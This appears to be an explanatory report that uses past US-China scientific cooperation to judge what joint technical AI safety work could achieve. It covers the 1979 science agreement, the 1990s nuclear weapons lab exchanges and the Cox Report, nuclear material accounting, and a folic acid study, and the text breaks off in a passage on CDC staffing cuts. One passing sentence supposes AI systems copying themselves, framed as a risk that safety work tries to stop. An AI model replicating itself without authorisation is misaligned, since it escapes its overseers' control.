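# What joint technical AI safety work with China could achieve, judging by past scientific cooperation

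## Joint safety research and the agreement behind US-China science

Joint technical AI safety work is research or testing that teams from two or more countries do under a shared plan to make AI systems safer. The American and Chinese governments have done very little of it. But scientists from both countries, and from Britain, have worked together for decades on influenza, particle physics, energy and climate, sometimes on topics close to national security. Their experience gives some idea of what a joint project on AI could achieve and what its drawbacks might be.

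*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) takes "technical" work to mean research and development in computer science, engineering, mathematics and similar fields that makes AI systems safer or improves the methods for governing them. This includes alignment research, evaluation and verification, but not discussions about regulation.

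Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer, and developers then train the model to give answers like those. The method also makes the model more useful, so a partner who learns it for safety also gets a better product. An improvement in what models can do that is a side effect of safety research is called a capability spillover.

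An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To find out whether a new model would help an untrained person handle a dangerous virus, a team might ask it several hundred questions on the subject and have virologists grade the answers. The questions themselves can reveal sensitive information, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics involve information relevant to national security that could leak to the partner.

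Verification means checking by technical means that a claim about a model, a data centre or an agreement is true. For example, if a company lets outsiders test a model and later releases a model under the same name, an inspector with a digital fingerprint of the tested file can compare it with the file now in use, without knowing how the model works. Rivals have developed verification methods together before. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked on ways to verify limits on nuclear arms in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped advance arms control agreements.

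### Coordination and collaboration

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation, a word officials use for almost any friendly contact, into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, parties acknowledge a shared view, or agree on a goal and each pursue it at home, while in collaboration they pursue the goal jointly. The 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement is an example of coordination, since ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent about how to develop and use AI, but the statement came with no joint work. The American and British AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, collaborated when they ran a testing exercise together.

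A joint test differs from a government statement largely in that someone has to share access to a model, a set of questions or a desk in a laboratory. In return, each side learns how the other really works.

Countries can share useful safety technology without a joint project. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries stood to gain from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A laboratory that found a reliable way to stop AI systems from copying themselves might one day have to decide whether to share it in the same way.

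Academics collaborate without waiting for governments. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' main foreign partner and has remained so since, though most AI safety papers by American researchers have no foreign co-author. These collaborations are mostly between individuals. Government agencies need a legal framework to work together, and the one between the United States and China dates from before most current AI researchers were born.

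### The agreement of 1979

On 31 January 1979, weeks after the United States and China established diplomatic relations, Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on cooperation in science and technology. It was the first major agreement between the two governments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The agreement is not a treaty, so it did not need the Senate's approval.

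The original text, available from the USC US-China Institute as *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979*, has only eleven articles. They cover agriculture, energy, space, health, environment, earth sciences, engineering and any other field on which the two sides agree. They permit exchanges of scientists, students and information, joint courses and conferences, and "joint research, development and testing". That last phrase would have covered an AI evaluation as written. The agreement also allows universities and other institutions to take part, as well as agencies, and scientists from third countries, such as Britain, if both sides consent.

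The agreement requires no specific action and provides no money. An American agency and its Chinese counterpart sign a protocol under it that sets the subject, the procedures, who pays, and who owns the resulting intellectual property. More specific sub-agreements can follow. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and China's Ministry of Science and Technology plan and monitor the work through a joint commission. The Congressional Research Service counted about 30 agency protocols and 40 sub-agreements, with the Departments of Agriculture, Energy, and Health and Human Services holding the most.

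The serious bargaining has always happened in the sub-agreements. Amanda DeMarco, a historian in training at the University of California San Diego, traces this to the drafting in *From Collaboration to Controversy* (2024). She found that China sent its draft on 1 January 1979, closely modelled on agreements it had just made with France and West Germany, and wanted all of them to match. The Americans replied two days later. With so little room in the main text, the two sides put the substance into the sub-agreements, starting that same month with high-energy physics. Export controls were handled separately from the beginning. An AI safety project would therefore need its own protocol, with two agencies willing to sign and pay for it.

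National law also takes precedence over the agreement. For years, Chinese rules on technology imports assigned improvements made in China to the Chinese side, while the agreement called for fair sharing. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a lawyer's commentary, explains that the rules ranked higher and that the science ministry that had negotiated the agreement had no power to change them. China revised the rules in March 2019, after the United States had brought a case at the World Trade Organization.

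The critics' strongest figure also concerns ownership. In 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents that came out of projects under the agreement and that China had commercialised without commercial benefit to the United States. That is a real cost, but a count of patents doesn't measure their value, and the Congressional Research Service gives no matching figure for what American firms earned. Supporters point to other gains: access to China and protection there for American scientists, large pools of research subjects, and health studies that follow people over many years.

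### From routine renewal to lapse

The agreement ran for five years at a time, and for most of its history the two governments renewed it as a formality. They added an annex on intellectual property in 1991. In 2016 and 2017 they agreed to short extensions for the first time while they argued over a new version of that annex, and they let the agreement lapse before settling the dispute. The U.S. Department of State's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018), the official text of one of these extensions, records that the agreement terminated on 26 October 2017. At the end of January 2018 the two sides signed a six-month extension, backdated to the day after the termination, and they renewed the agreement in full later that year.

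The agreement next came up for renewal on 27 August 2023, in a year when the United States had shot down an alleged Chinese spy balloon and relations were very poor. Negotiators signed a six-month extension in Beijing on 31 August, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison Libraries' catalogue entry for *Scientific and technical cooperation* (2023). *Seminal US-China science pact renewed for 5 years*, by Han and Razdan in the *South China Morning Post*, reports that they agreed on another six months in February 2024. The agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024.

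Under the 1979 text, accords already signed stay valid if the main agreement ends, which limits the damage from a lapse. Some protocols, however, last only as long as the agreement does, and the extension of January 2018 had to revive them along with it. A partner who wants a project to continue through a diplomatic dispute would benefit from checking which kind of protocol covers it.

On 13 December 2024, five weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, the two governments signed a protocol that amended the agreement and extended it for five years. The extension started from 27 August 2024, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024). That date formally removed the gap, as had happened in 2018. The current term ends in August 2029.

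### The narrower text of December 2024

The State Department said the renewed agreement is limited to basic research and does not support work to develop critical and emerging technologies, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. An American official gave earthquake sensor data as a typical subject, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. AFP's *Washington, Beijing renew stalled scientific cooperation agreement* (2024) reported that the two countries can also still cooperate on oceanography, meteorology, agriculture and health, including vaccines, and that either side can leave the agreement if the other fails to comply. More US government agencies now review each current or proposed project.

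Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy examined the published text in *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They call the change in scope radical. The old text encouraged work between universities and in every discipline, while the new one covers government-to-government work in the hard sciences. The new text also has an annex that lets agencies exchange government data on reciprocal terms if they choose to. This matters because China's 2021 Data Security Law has made it harder to work with data there.

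Seligsohn and Kennedy cite two clauses on the safety of researchers, only one of which is new. The older one, which appears word for word in the 1979 agreement, promises "best efforts" to ease entry, exit and access to places and data. The new one is blunter, but it states only that both governments "should" not arbitrarily detain, harass or threaten people over work under the agreement, or bar them from leaving the country.

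Some of the narrowing brought the text closer to usual American practice. DeMarco notes that most American science agreements cover only exchanges between governments, and that the China text was broader because China had drafted it. The changes did not satisfy critics. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) quotes John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, who called the renewal "a clear attempt to tie the hands of the incoming administration". China IPR complained instead that the new text does not cover private firms or provide for exchanging information on patents. Nobody will settle the argument over who profits without that exchange.

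### What this leaves for AI

On a plain reading, the renewed agreement does not cover AI safety research. AI is the obvious example of a critical and emerging technology, and before the signing DeMarco reported that a renewal was expected to exclude both AI and quantum computing.

The State Department's phrase concerns the development of such technologies, which leaves some room to argue that it doesn't cover all safety work. A team that tests a finished model, or designs a tamper-evident seal for a server, develops no new AI. Existing sub-agreements already cover standards and measurement, and the American office that evaluates AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the government's standards institute. A protocol for measuring a model's error rate might therefore pass as measurement science. But the agencies that review proposals would have to accept this, and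 a sceptic among them could point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is both a safety method and a commercial improvement. Verification tools and testing methods would probably be easier to get approved than alignment research.

Limiting the agreement to governments may matter as much as limiting its subjects. Private companies build most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and universities do much of the safety research. Neither group is now covered by the agreement. They never needed it to work with Chinese colleagues and may still do so, subject to export controls and to research security rules, which are meant to stop sensitive knowledge leaking through scientific contacts. But they have lost some political cover. Seligsohn and Kennedy suggest that universities could endorse the agreement's principles themselves, which would take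 little effort and might help.

The renewed agreement was still in place in May 2026, when the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described it as narrower and listed public health, environmental science and disaster prevention among its fields. But it had become harder to use. In April 2025, the State Department published the text, and press reports that month suggested that the department would close the office responsible for such agreements. The US National Institutes of Health barred its grant recipients from passing money to foreign collaborators. In 2025, CSIS judged work between the two governments "highly constrained" and did not expect that to change soon.

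In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University to its list of foreign institutions that it accuses of "problematic activities". The list now has 130 entries, 88 of them Chinese, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). China's commerce ministry protested and promised unspecified "necessary measures". *China Daily* is a state newspaper and quotes only critics of the list, but the worry that the list will hinder joint research is plausible. In March 2026, four months before Fudan was listed, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation that convenes scientists from both countries, met Chinese scholars there to compare rules for frontier AI. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*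 (2026), but it is separate from the science agreement and involves no shared research.

Yaqi Li's student prize essay for China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), argues that AI researchers can cooperate without their governments. Li says research contacts on AI governance intensified while official policy cooperation broke down, because private foundations pay for them and they need no diplomatic agreement. These contacts have lasted, but most of Li's examples are consensus statements and Track II dialogues, meetings of experts who do not speak for their governments. A jointly written glossary of AI terms comes closest to collaboration. None of the examples required either side to open a model or a laboratory to the other, and the older sciences have far more experience with that harder kind of work.

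### Four questions for past programmes

Past scientific cooperation is imperfect evidence about AI. Most of the older programmes dealt with slower-moving subjects controlled by governments or universities, whereas private companies own most frontier models, guard them as products and replace them within months.

With that caution, the same four questions apply to every programme, from the contacts between nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s to the British centre that inspected Huawei's equipment:

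- What did it deliver? Meetings and signatures count for little here. A result counts if neither side would have had it alone, or not as soon.
- What did it expose? This includes knowledge, patents and access that one side gained at the other's expense, and also cases where nobody can establish whether a loss occurred.
- How did the partners build trust? Some relied on contracts and inspection, others on years of personal acquaintance, and a new project can copy a contract much faster than a friendship.
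- What ended or limited it? A programme that finished its work teaches something different from one that a law, a budget cut or a political crisis stopped.

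## Nuclear weapons laboratories, 1994 to 1999

In the 1990s, scientists from the laboratories that designed American and Chinese nuclear weapons worked together on guarding nuclear material and on ways to check compliance with arms control treaties. This programme is the closest precedent for joint AI safety work, because the partners were rivals and both countries relied on the technology for their defence. The scientists built a model storage facility near Beijing, and each side saw more of the other than was usual. The work stopped in 1999, after a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing warhead designs.

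### Early visits

Hecker recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that the contacts grew out of a friendship between Ray Nix, later a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai. The two worked in the same research group in Copenhagen in the 1960s. In July 1978 Yang visited Los Alamos with an official delegation and gave a talk on the surface of a 2,500-year-old Chinese sword. He was close to the Chinese weapons programme, though few people knew how close, even in China.

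In 1982 Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site in the northwest. No Westerner had been there before. Agnew went as a private citizen, walked through the tunnels and, with his hosts' permission, took home some rock cores. His former colleagues wanted to know the site's geology because it helps them estimate the size of an explosion from its tremors. The Chinese asked him many questions about American weapons, and he said he told them very little.

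John Hopkins, who led the weapons programme at Los Alamos, followed in June 1990 with his wife Adele, a chemist, and three others. According to Hecker, the Chinese knew that only the Hopkinses were full weapons scientists and that the other three had ties to American intelligence. They let all five in, so neither side can have thought of these trips as purely scientific.

### The letters of 1994 and 1995

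In February 1994 Yang brought senior figures from the Chinese weapons programme to the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. They also asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the Hopkins visit, but the Department of Energy refused. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, went to China in March and found lax or non-existent security at a civilian nuclear institute near Beijing. He then wrote a paper urging the department to start a joint programme.

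In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, formally asked the Department of Energy to establish contacts between American and Chinese weapons scientists, at first only on arms control and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes his letter from the viewpoint of a project manager at Sandia. The department replied in October. In January 1995 the directors of the three American laboratories wrote to their counterparts at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, and the academy accepted.

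Between those letters, in October 1994, Hecker spent a week in China and visited the academy's main site at Mianyang in Sichuan. Yang had advised him to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". A scientist could deal with the academy directly, because its director could approve foreign collaborations himself, while an official had to go through the military. The hosts were open and curious. Hecker did not know that they were also preparing a nuclear test, which took place at Lop Nur that week, on 7 October.

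The hosts gave him a list of eight possible subjects, among them computational physics, the behaviour of materials under shock waves, and laser fusion. Hecker wanted to begin with basic science, because he thought it the best way to build trust, and to include the safety of the weapons themselves. The State Department chose a narrower programme. In 1995 American officials approved these subjects:

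- protecting, controlling and accounting for nuclear material
- technology for monitoring nuclear material and processes
- technical questions about verifying the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which was then under negotiation
- atmospheric science, where it helps to detect nuclear activity.

They later added export controls. On the Chinese side, the academy worked mainly through its headquarters and a Beijing institute that does calculations for warhead design. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body, also took part. As of June 1998, the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, still did not have its government's permission to join.

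The Americans took elaborate precautions against spying. Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist who worked on the programme, describes them in *The Cox Committee Report: An Assessment* (1999), a collection by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues that Michael May edited at Stanford. Chinese visitors could not enter areas where staff did classified work, except for the director's office when protocol required it. Americans travelling to China brought their own interpreters, moved as a group and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. Counterintelligence officers briefed them before each trip and questioned them afterwards, and the embassy in Beijing had to approve every visit.

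At its peak the programme paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory, or about six people in total, whose work was supervised by six government bodies. Each country paid its own costs, whereas the United States also sent money to Russia in a similar programme.

Hecker thinks the controls did harm. His colleagues could not follow up the research they had discussed in Mianyang and lost touch with many of the weapons scientists they had met. His colleagues hoped that success in the permitted subjects would lead to a wider programme later.

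### How nuclear material accounting works

A bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium, so the owner of a large stock has to be able to notice a small loss. Busch (2002), in *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting*, explains the usual methods. They work roughly like this:

1. The operator sorts the material by how useful it would be to a thief, taking account of its type, quantity, dilution and radioactivity.
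2. The most attractive material goes into a vault behind at least two barriers, with alarms and armed guards. Nobody may enter alone, so the door may need two keys that no one person holds.
3. Staff measure whatever enters or leaves the area, including waste. Some instruments do this by detecting neutrons or gamma rays from a container, so that nobody has to open it.
4. From time to time staff measure everything still in the area and compare the result with the records.

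The difference is called material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured waste − closing stock

Suppose a store begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships 15 and measures 0.5 as waste. It should then hold 104.5 kilograms. If staff find 104.3, 0.2 kilograms are unaccounted for. That is no cause for alarm if the measurements have a combined error of 0.3 kilograms, but if the error is only 0.05, staff should investigate. A thief could still take less than the error each time, so a store also needs cameras and tamper-resistant seals.

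China had adopted this calculation in its 1990 rules, after decades of using paper ledgers. But Busch found that enforcement was weak and that the country relied mostly on "guards, guns, and gates" and on the loyalty of its workers. He suspected that staff at some plants could not say exactly how much material they held. His account is partly inference, because outsiders knew little about Chinese plants and he assumed they shared the faults of the Soviet plants they were modeled on.

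The subject suited rivals because a scientist can explain how to weigh and seal a container of plutonium without revealing anything about the bomb it might go into.

### The demonstration near Beijing

The scientists held their first workshop on these methods in January 1996. In the spring of 1997 Sandia gave a two-week course in Beijing on designing protection for nuclear sites. Chinese and American specialists then worked together at each other's laboratories to write the specifications for a model storage room, which they built at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, near Beijing. The room opened on 21 July 1998, a few weeks after President Clinton's Beijing summit.

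The room held real nuclear material. Prindle reports that China supplied the building, the material and the instruments for measuring it. The Americans brought sensors, software and a computer that displayed alarms and entries. Visitors from the Chinese government and nuclear industry could see card readers, a device that recognised people by the shape of their hands, radiation detectors at the door and a bar-code inventory. Scientists from the academy and the three American laboratories also jointly wrote and published an introduction to the subject in English and Chinese.

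The partners produced this together, but it was still only a model. Late in 1998 they drew up a preliminary schedule for using one of the techniques at a working fuel plant, but they never got to carry it out. Busch concluded that the programme stopped before it could significantly improve the protection of Chinese nuclear material.

### What each side learned

The Americans learned a good deal about a weapons complex they had known mostly from a distance. At Mianyang, Hecker saw primitive facilities, some hidden in the hills because China had once feared Soviet bombing. He and his colleagues concluded from conversations that Chinese warheads probably lacked "one-point safety", a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear blast if an accident sets off the explosive at any single point. The Chinese also seemed not to use explosives that resist fire and impact, and they relied on careful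 handling instead.

In August 1997, eighteen of the academy's scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend a workshop on export controls. They wanted to know how American weapons scientists advise their government on which goods to control, and one of the academy's representatives concluded that in China too "the government has to listen to us". The American embassy called the workshop its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear programme.

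Even a refusal could be informative. In 1996 the Americans suggested that both countries analyse the tremors from mining explosions, so that test-ban monitors would not mistake them for nuclear tests. According to Prindle, the academy answered that the work was outside its field. The Northwest Institute worried that the data might help someone calculate the size of China's past nuclear tests. An AI company might turn down a joint evaluation for a similar reason, if results on harmless questions could help a rival interpret the company's older, secret results.

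China learned modern methods of accounting for and protecting nuclear material, and its scientists saw how a weapons laboratory can contribute to arms control. Hecker believes the Chinese were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in particular facts about weapons. The academy later rebuilt itself on the model of American laboratories, with its own graduate school and large experimental facilities.

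Hecker uses this to argue that China did not simply copy American bombs. It also weakens his case that the contacts were harmless, because a better-run weapons laboratory is a military gain even if nobody reveals a secret. But the visits were only one source of that knowledge. Many Chinese scientists had trained at American universities, and the United States had openly described how it planned to maintain its weapons without testing them.

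China also worked with Russia. Hecker found in Russian publications that specialists from a Russian weapons laboratory went to Mianyang in May 1993 to calibrate pressure sensors, which are useful in weapons research. A letter from the academy's president shows that the cooperation was still going on in 2020. It seems to have rarely covered the security of nuclear material. The Americans protected their knowledge by keeping weapons science out of their own programme, but this did not isolate the academy.

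### The Cox Report

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican from California, to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October it widened the inquiry to spying at the nuclear weapons laboratories. The committee finished a classified report in January 1999 and published a censored version on 25 May.

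The committee's main evidence on warheads came from a Chinese man who walked into an American intelligence office in Taiwan in 1995 with secret Chinese documents. They contained details of the W-88, a warhead used on American submarine missiles. The committee concluded that China had stolen information on seven warheads, including every type then deployed on American ballistic missiles, and that this made its knowledge of warhead design equal to that of the United States.

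The committee's members also criticised the exchanges between laboratories. They alleged that managers from the Chinese academy had used visits to collect intelligence, that the visits had helped China identify American scientists to target, and that Chinese scientists had misled the Americans about their aims. They added that the US government had never properly weighed the risks of the exchanges against the benefits.

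*The New York Times* had already reported a breach at Los Alamos on 6 March 1999, and two days later the government announced that it had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist there. Prosecutors charged Lee with moving large amounts of restricted data to an insecure computer, but never with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to a single count. The judge apologised to him, and the newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker has little sympathy for the prosecution but still calls Lee's security breaches egregious.

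China broke off the joint work. In February 1999 the Northwest Institute told the Americans that technical work on the test ban would have to wait, and the China Institute of Atomic Energy postponed a visit. China's chief arms control official, Sha Zukang, then withdrew from a meeting at Sandia, saying that his presence at an American laboratory would inflame passions further. Other cancellations followed, while Congress and American agencies also discouraged contact.

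### What the evidence supports

In an assessment of the Cox Report written with colleagues, the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston objected to the report's picture of China as a country where a few party leaders direct everything towards military strength. The Cox committee had cited a policy of using civilian production to support the military as if it covered the whole economy. Johnston showed from the committee's own source that the policy applied to state arms factories, which made about 5 per cent of China's industrial output.

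Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had been a wartime consultant at Los Alamos, reviewed the committee's claims about warheads. He found that it gave evidence for the theft of W-88 information but hardly any for the other thefts it alleged, and that it wrongly stated that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb. The committee also did not say how much of the allegedly stolen information was already public, or how much the Chinese had worked out for themselves.

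Di Capua wrote that the committee had not mentioned the exchange programme's controls on visitors and had produced no evidence that a secret had passed through the programme. He had helped to run it and so had an interest in defending it. But Busch, who had no part in it, also reports that the programme was cleared of any involvement in the espionage scandal.

The critics did not disprove Chinese espionage. In April 1999 a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which assessed the damage for the director of central intelligence, concluded that China had obtained classified information by spying, including at least basic design information on several modern American warheads. The panel thought this had probably sped up China's weapons work, and that China had more likely used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel could not determine how much spying had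 contributed compared with publications, contacts between scientists and China's own research.

The timing suggests that the programme itself was not the source of the W-88 leak, since American intelligence received the documents about the warhead in 1995, before the first joint workshop. The leak could still have come from the looser contacts of the 1980s, and nobody has publicly established where it occurred.

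A 2025 history by Hui Zhang, a researcher at Harvard, which Hecker cites, shows that between 1992 and 1996 China had already done much of the testing needed for a new generation of warheads. This undercuts one of Panofsky's arguments. He doubted that China would field such warheads, because it had given up nuclear testing and a new design would need tests. The test during Hecker's visit demonstrated principles that later allowed China to put several warheads on one missile. The committee was right to expect better Chinese weapons, but this does not show that the exchanges produced them.

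The committee also had a point about weighing the risks and benefits of the contacts. Jeremiah's panel called for such an assessment, but warned that the contacts could be valuable for nuclear safety and should not simply be ended. A new AI project would be easier to defend if both governments agreed at the start to record who met whom, which files were exchanged and what each side got in return.

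### The attempt to start again

In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, told Hecker that he would like to resume the work. The general in charge of China's weapons research first wanted a letter from the American government stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues to accept the word "legal" but not "beneficial", and he gave up after several attempts in 2005 and 2006.

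The letter mattered because the Cox Report had humiliated people in China too. Much of the Chinese public believed its claims, and the scientists honoured for building China's bomb found that even their friends and relatives thought they had copied it. The government organised a gala and gave them medals. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration put the two statements in writing, so the weapons laboratories did not resume direct cooperation.

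### Narrower work that continued

Civilian cooperation recovered, helped by a separate agreement on peaceful nuclear technology that the two governments had made in 1997. In 2005 they held another demonstration near Beijing, Pregenzer reports in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (2011). Before the 2008 Olympics, American specialists helped China protect radioactive sources near the venues, including some that a terrorist could have used to contaminate a city. Hecker counts improvements at 11 facilities and thousands of sources removed from other places.

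In January 2011 the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security centre in Beijing, with test facilities modelled largely on Sandia's. It opened on 18 March 2016 and trains people from China and other countries in the region. The centre is the most lasting result of this cooperation, although it depended on civilian institutions and opened 17 years after the weapons laboratories stopped working together.

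It is less clear how the cooperation affected the security of China's military stocks. Hecker believes it greatly improved protection at all Chinese nuclear sites, because the military could learn from the civilian institute. In the same history he makes the safer claim that the Americans aren't sure how much the military adopted, because they lost their direct contacts in 1999.

American and Chinese specialists also helped to convert small research reactors that China had supplied to Ghana and Nigeria. The reactors ran on highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs, and the conversion replaced it with low-enriched fuel, which cannot. Busch lists three reactors of the same family in China, each of only 27 kilowatts but with fuel enriched to 90 per cent. Converting such a reactor removes a risk that worries both governments and reveals nothing about either country's weapons.

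### Permissive action links

During Agnew's visit to Lop Nur, the Chinese had asked for help with permissive action links, which are coded locks meant to prevent unauthorised detonation. The United States had shared their basic designs with the Soviet Union two decades earlier. Agnew took the request to Washington and supported it, but Department of Energy officials told him that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help.

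Hecker writes that Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The legal argument does look weak, because the treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and China had been a nuclear power since 1964. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had gone to Russia for the locks instead.

Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, argues that rivals can share simple safety devices more easily than complex ones. A general description of a simple lock may be enough for the other country's engineers to work out the details. Complex devices depend on the design of a particular weapon, so sharing them requires engineers to work together for a long time, and each side risks revealing how its weapons work.

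The argument fits the help the United States gave the Soviet Union. It also helps explain why weapon safety was so hard to include in the 1994 programme, since one-point safety depends on how the explosive surrounds the nuclear core. It fits the refusal to help China in the 1980s less well, because American officials could have given China the same general description they had given the Soviet Union, and they cited the law rather than the difficulty of explaining the device.

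AI safety has both kinds of problem. A laboratory can explain in a few pages how to take a digital fingerprint of a model file. But to help a rival protect its own model files from theft, the laboratory's engineers might need to see how the rival's computers are set up.

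## Public health: folic acid, influenza and the Wuhan grant

American and Chinese doctors followed a quarter of a million pregnancies to find out whether folic acid pills prevent birth defects, in the same years that weapons scientists from the two countries were first visiting each other. They published the result in 1999. Two decades later, the US government asked for laboratory notes from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which it had helped to fund, but never received them.

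### The folic acid study

The neural tube is the part of an embryo that becomes the brain and spinal cord. If it doesn't close properly, the child may have spina bifida, which can cause paralysis, or anencephaly, which causes death before birth or within days of it. The spine forms in the first 28 days, before many women know they are pregnant, so a vitamin helps only if a woman is already taking it. Neural tube defects affected about 4,000 American pregnancies a year in the 1990s, according to *Folic acid use in China reduces neural tube birth defects* (1999), an announcement by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

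A trial had already shown that folic acid, a B vitamin, prevents neural tube defects. The trial, described in *Prevention of neural tube defects* (Wald and Sneddon, 1991), randomly assigned women at 33 centres in seven countries to receive folic acid, seven other vitamins, both or neither. Researchers still disagreed about whether a daily pill with only 400 micrograms of folic acid would be enough.

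In 1993, China's health ministry began a campaign whose results could answer this question. It covered 21 counties, some in the northern province of Hebei, where the defects were very common, and others in Jiangsu and Zhejiang in the south, where rates were closer to American ones. Women joined a pregnancy register when they prepared to marry or became pregnant. Health workers advised all of them to take 400 micrograms of folic acid a day until the end of the third month of pregnancy. *RJ Berry and the China Study on Folic Acid* (2012), a profile of the study's American lead author, describes how doctors visited each woman every month, handed her a new bottle and counted the pills left in the old one.

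Researchers from the CDC and Beijing Medical University evaluated the campaign together. In *Prevention of neural-tube defects with folic acid in China* (1999), Berry and his colleagues reported 102 neural tube defects in the pregnancies of 130,142 women who had taken folic acid at any time, and 173 among 117,689 women who had taken none. These totals combine the two regions and include women who started the pills too late. A better comparison is between women who took the pills around the time of conception and women who registered before pregnancy but took none. The numbers of pregnancies in each region come from *Prevención de defectos del tubo neural*, a Spanish-language summary of the study.

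| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies in the study | 31,960 | 215,871 |
| Defects per 1,000 without folic acid | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Defects per 1,000 with folic acid around conception | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Difference per 1,000 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

In the north, the rate was 1.0 with folic acid and 4.8 without it, a relative reduction of about 79 per cent. Among northern women who took more than 80 per cent of their pills, the reduction was 85 per cent. In the south it was 41 per cent. The larger effect in the north makes sense because women there had less folate in their blood to begin with.

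The study was not randomised, so women who took the pills may also have eaten better or seen doctors more often, and those who took nearly every pill were probably careful in other ways too. The northern rate without folic acid is based on only 16 defects in 3,318 pregnancies. In the south, the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 3 to 64 per cent. But the earlier trial had already shown that folic acid prevents the defects, so it would have been hard to justify giving thousands of women a placebo. The Chinese study added good evidence that a small dose works in a large population.

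The study's effect on policy is harder to establish. Berry recalled that it "completely settled the debate" about the dose and was a catalyst for many countries, but he is not a neutral judge. The study can't explain the most prominent American decision, to add folic acid to enriched grain products, because regulators authorised that in 1996 and made it compulsory from January 1998, almost two years before the study was published. *Socioeconomic inequality in periconceptional folic acid supplementation in China* records that the Chinese government set a target for wider use in a plan for 2002 to 2010, and then included folic acid for rural women in the health reform that began in 2009, a decade after the study was published.

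The study did not require either side to reveal much secret information. Ethics boards at the CDC and at Peking University's medical school both approved it, according to *Preconception Hemoglobin Concentration and Risk of Low Birth Weight and Small-for-Gestational-Age*, a later paper that used the same register to study birth weight. American researchers got evidence from a region with far more neural tube defects than they could have found at home, and the Chinese ministry got an evaluation of its campaign that a leading foreign journal published.

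### Influenza and the office in Beijing

The folic acid team could take years over its analysis. Surveillance of influenza and similar diseases has to work much faster, because a warning is most useful in the first few weeks of an outbreak.

The exchange worked well in 2013. That spring, China reported the first known human infections with H7N9, a bird flu virus, and Chinese scientists promptly shared its genetic sequence. This let laboratories abroad begin work on tests and vaccines before they had a sample of the virus.

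The CDC also had its own staff in Beijing. One was the resident adviser to a programme that trains Chinese field epidemiologists, who investigate outbreaks on site to find out who is ill, how they caught the disease and whether it is spreading. The adviser worked with the people most likely to see a new disease early, so might hear about one before an official report reached Washington.

Linda Quick, the last person in that post before the pandemic, left in 2019, during the US-China trade dispute. She had learned that her government would discontinue the job from September, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Eliminated CDC Position Intended To Detect Disease Outbreaks In China* (2020). Her departure was part of a larger withdrawal, in which the CDC's staff in China fell from about 47 in January 2017 to about 14 by March 2020 (The Business Standard, *US slashed CDC staff inside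 China prior to coronavirus outbreak*). Most of these cuts took place at the Beijing office within about two years, according to Taylor's *U.S. slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* (2020).

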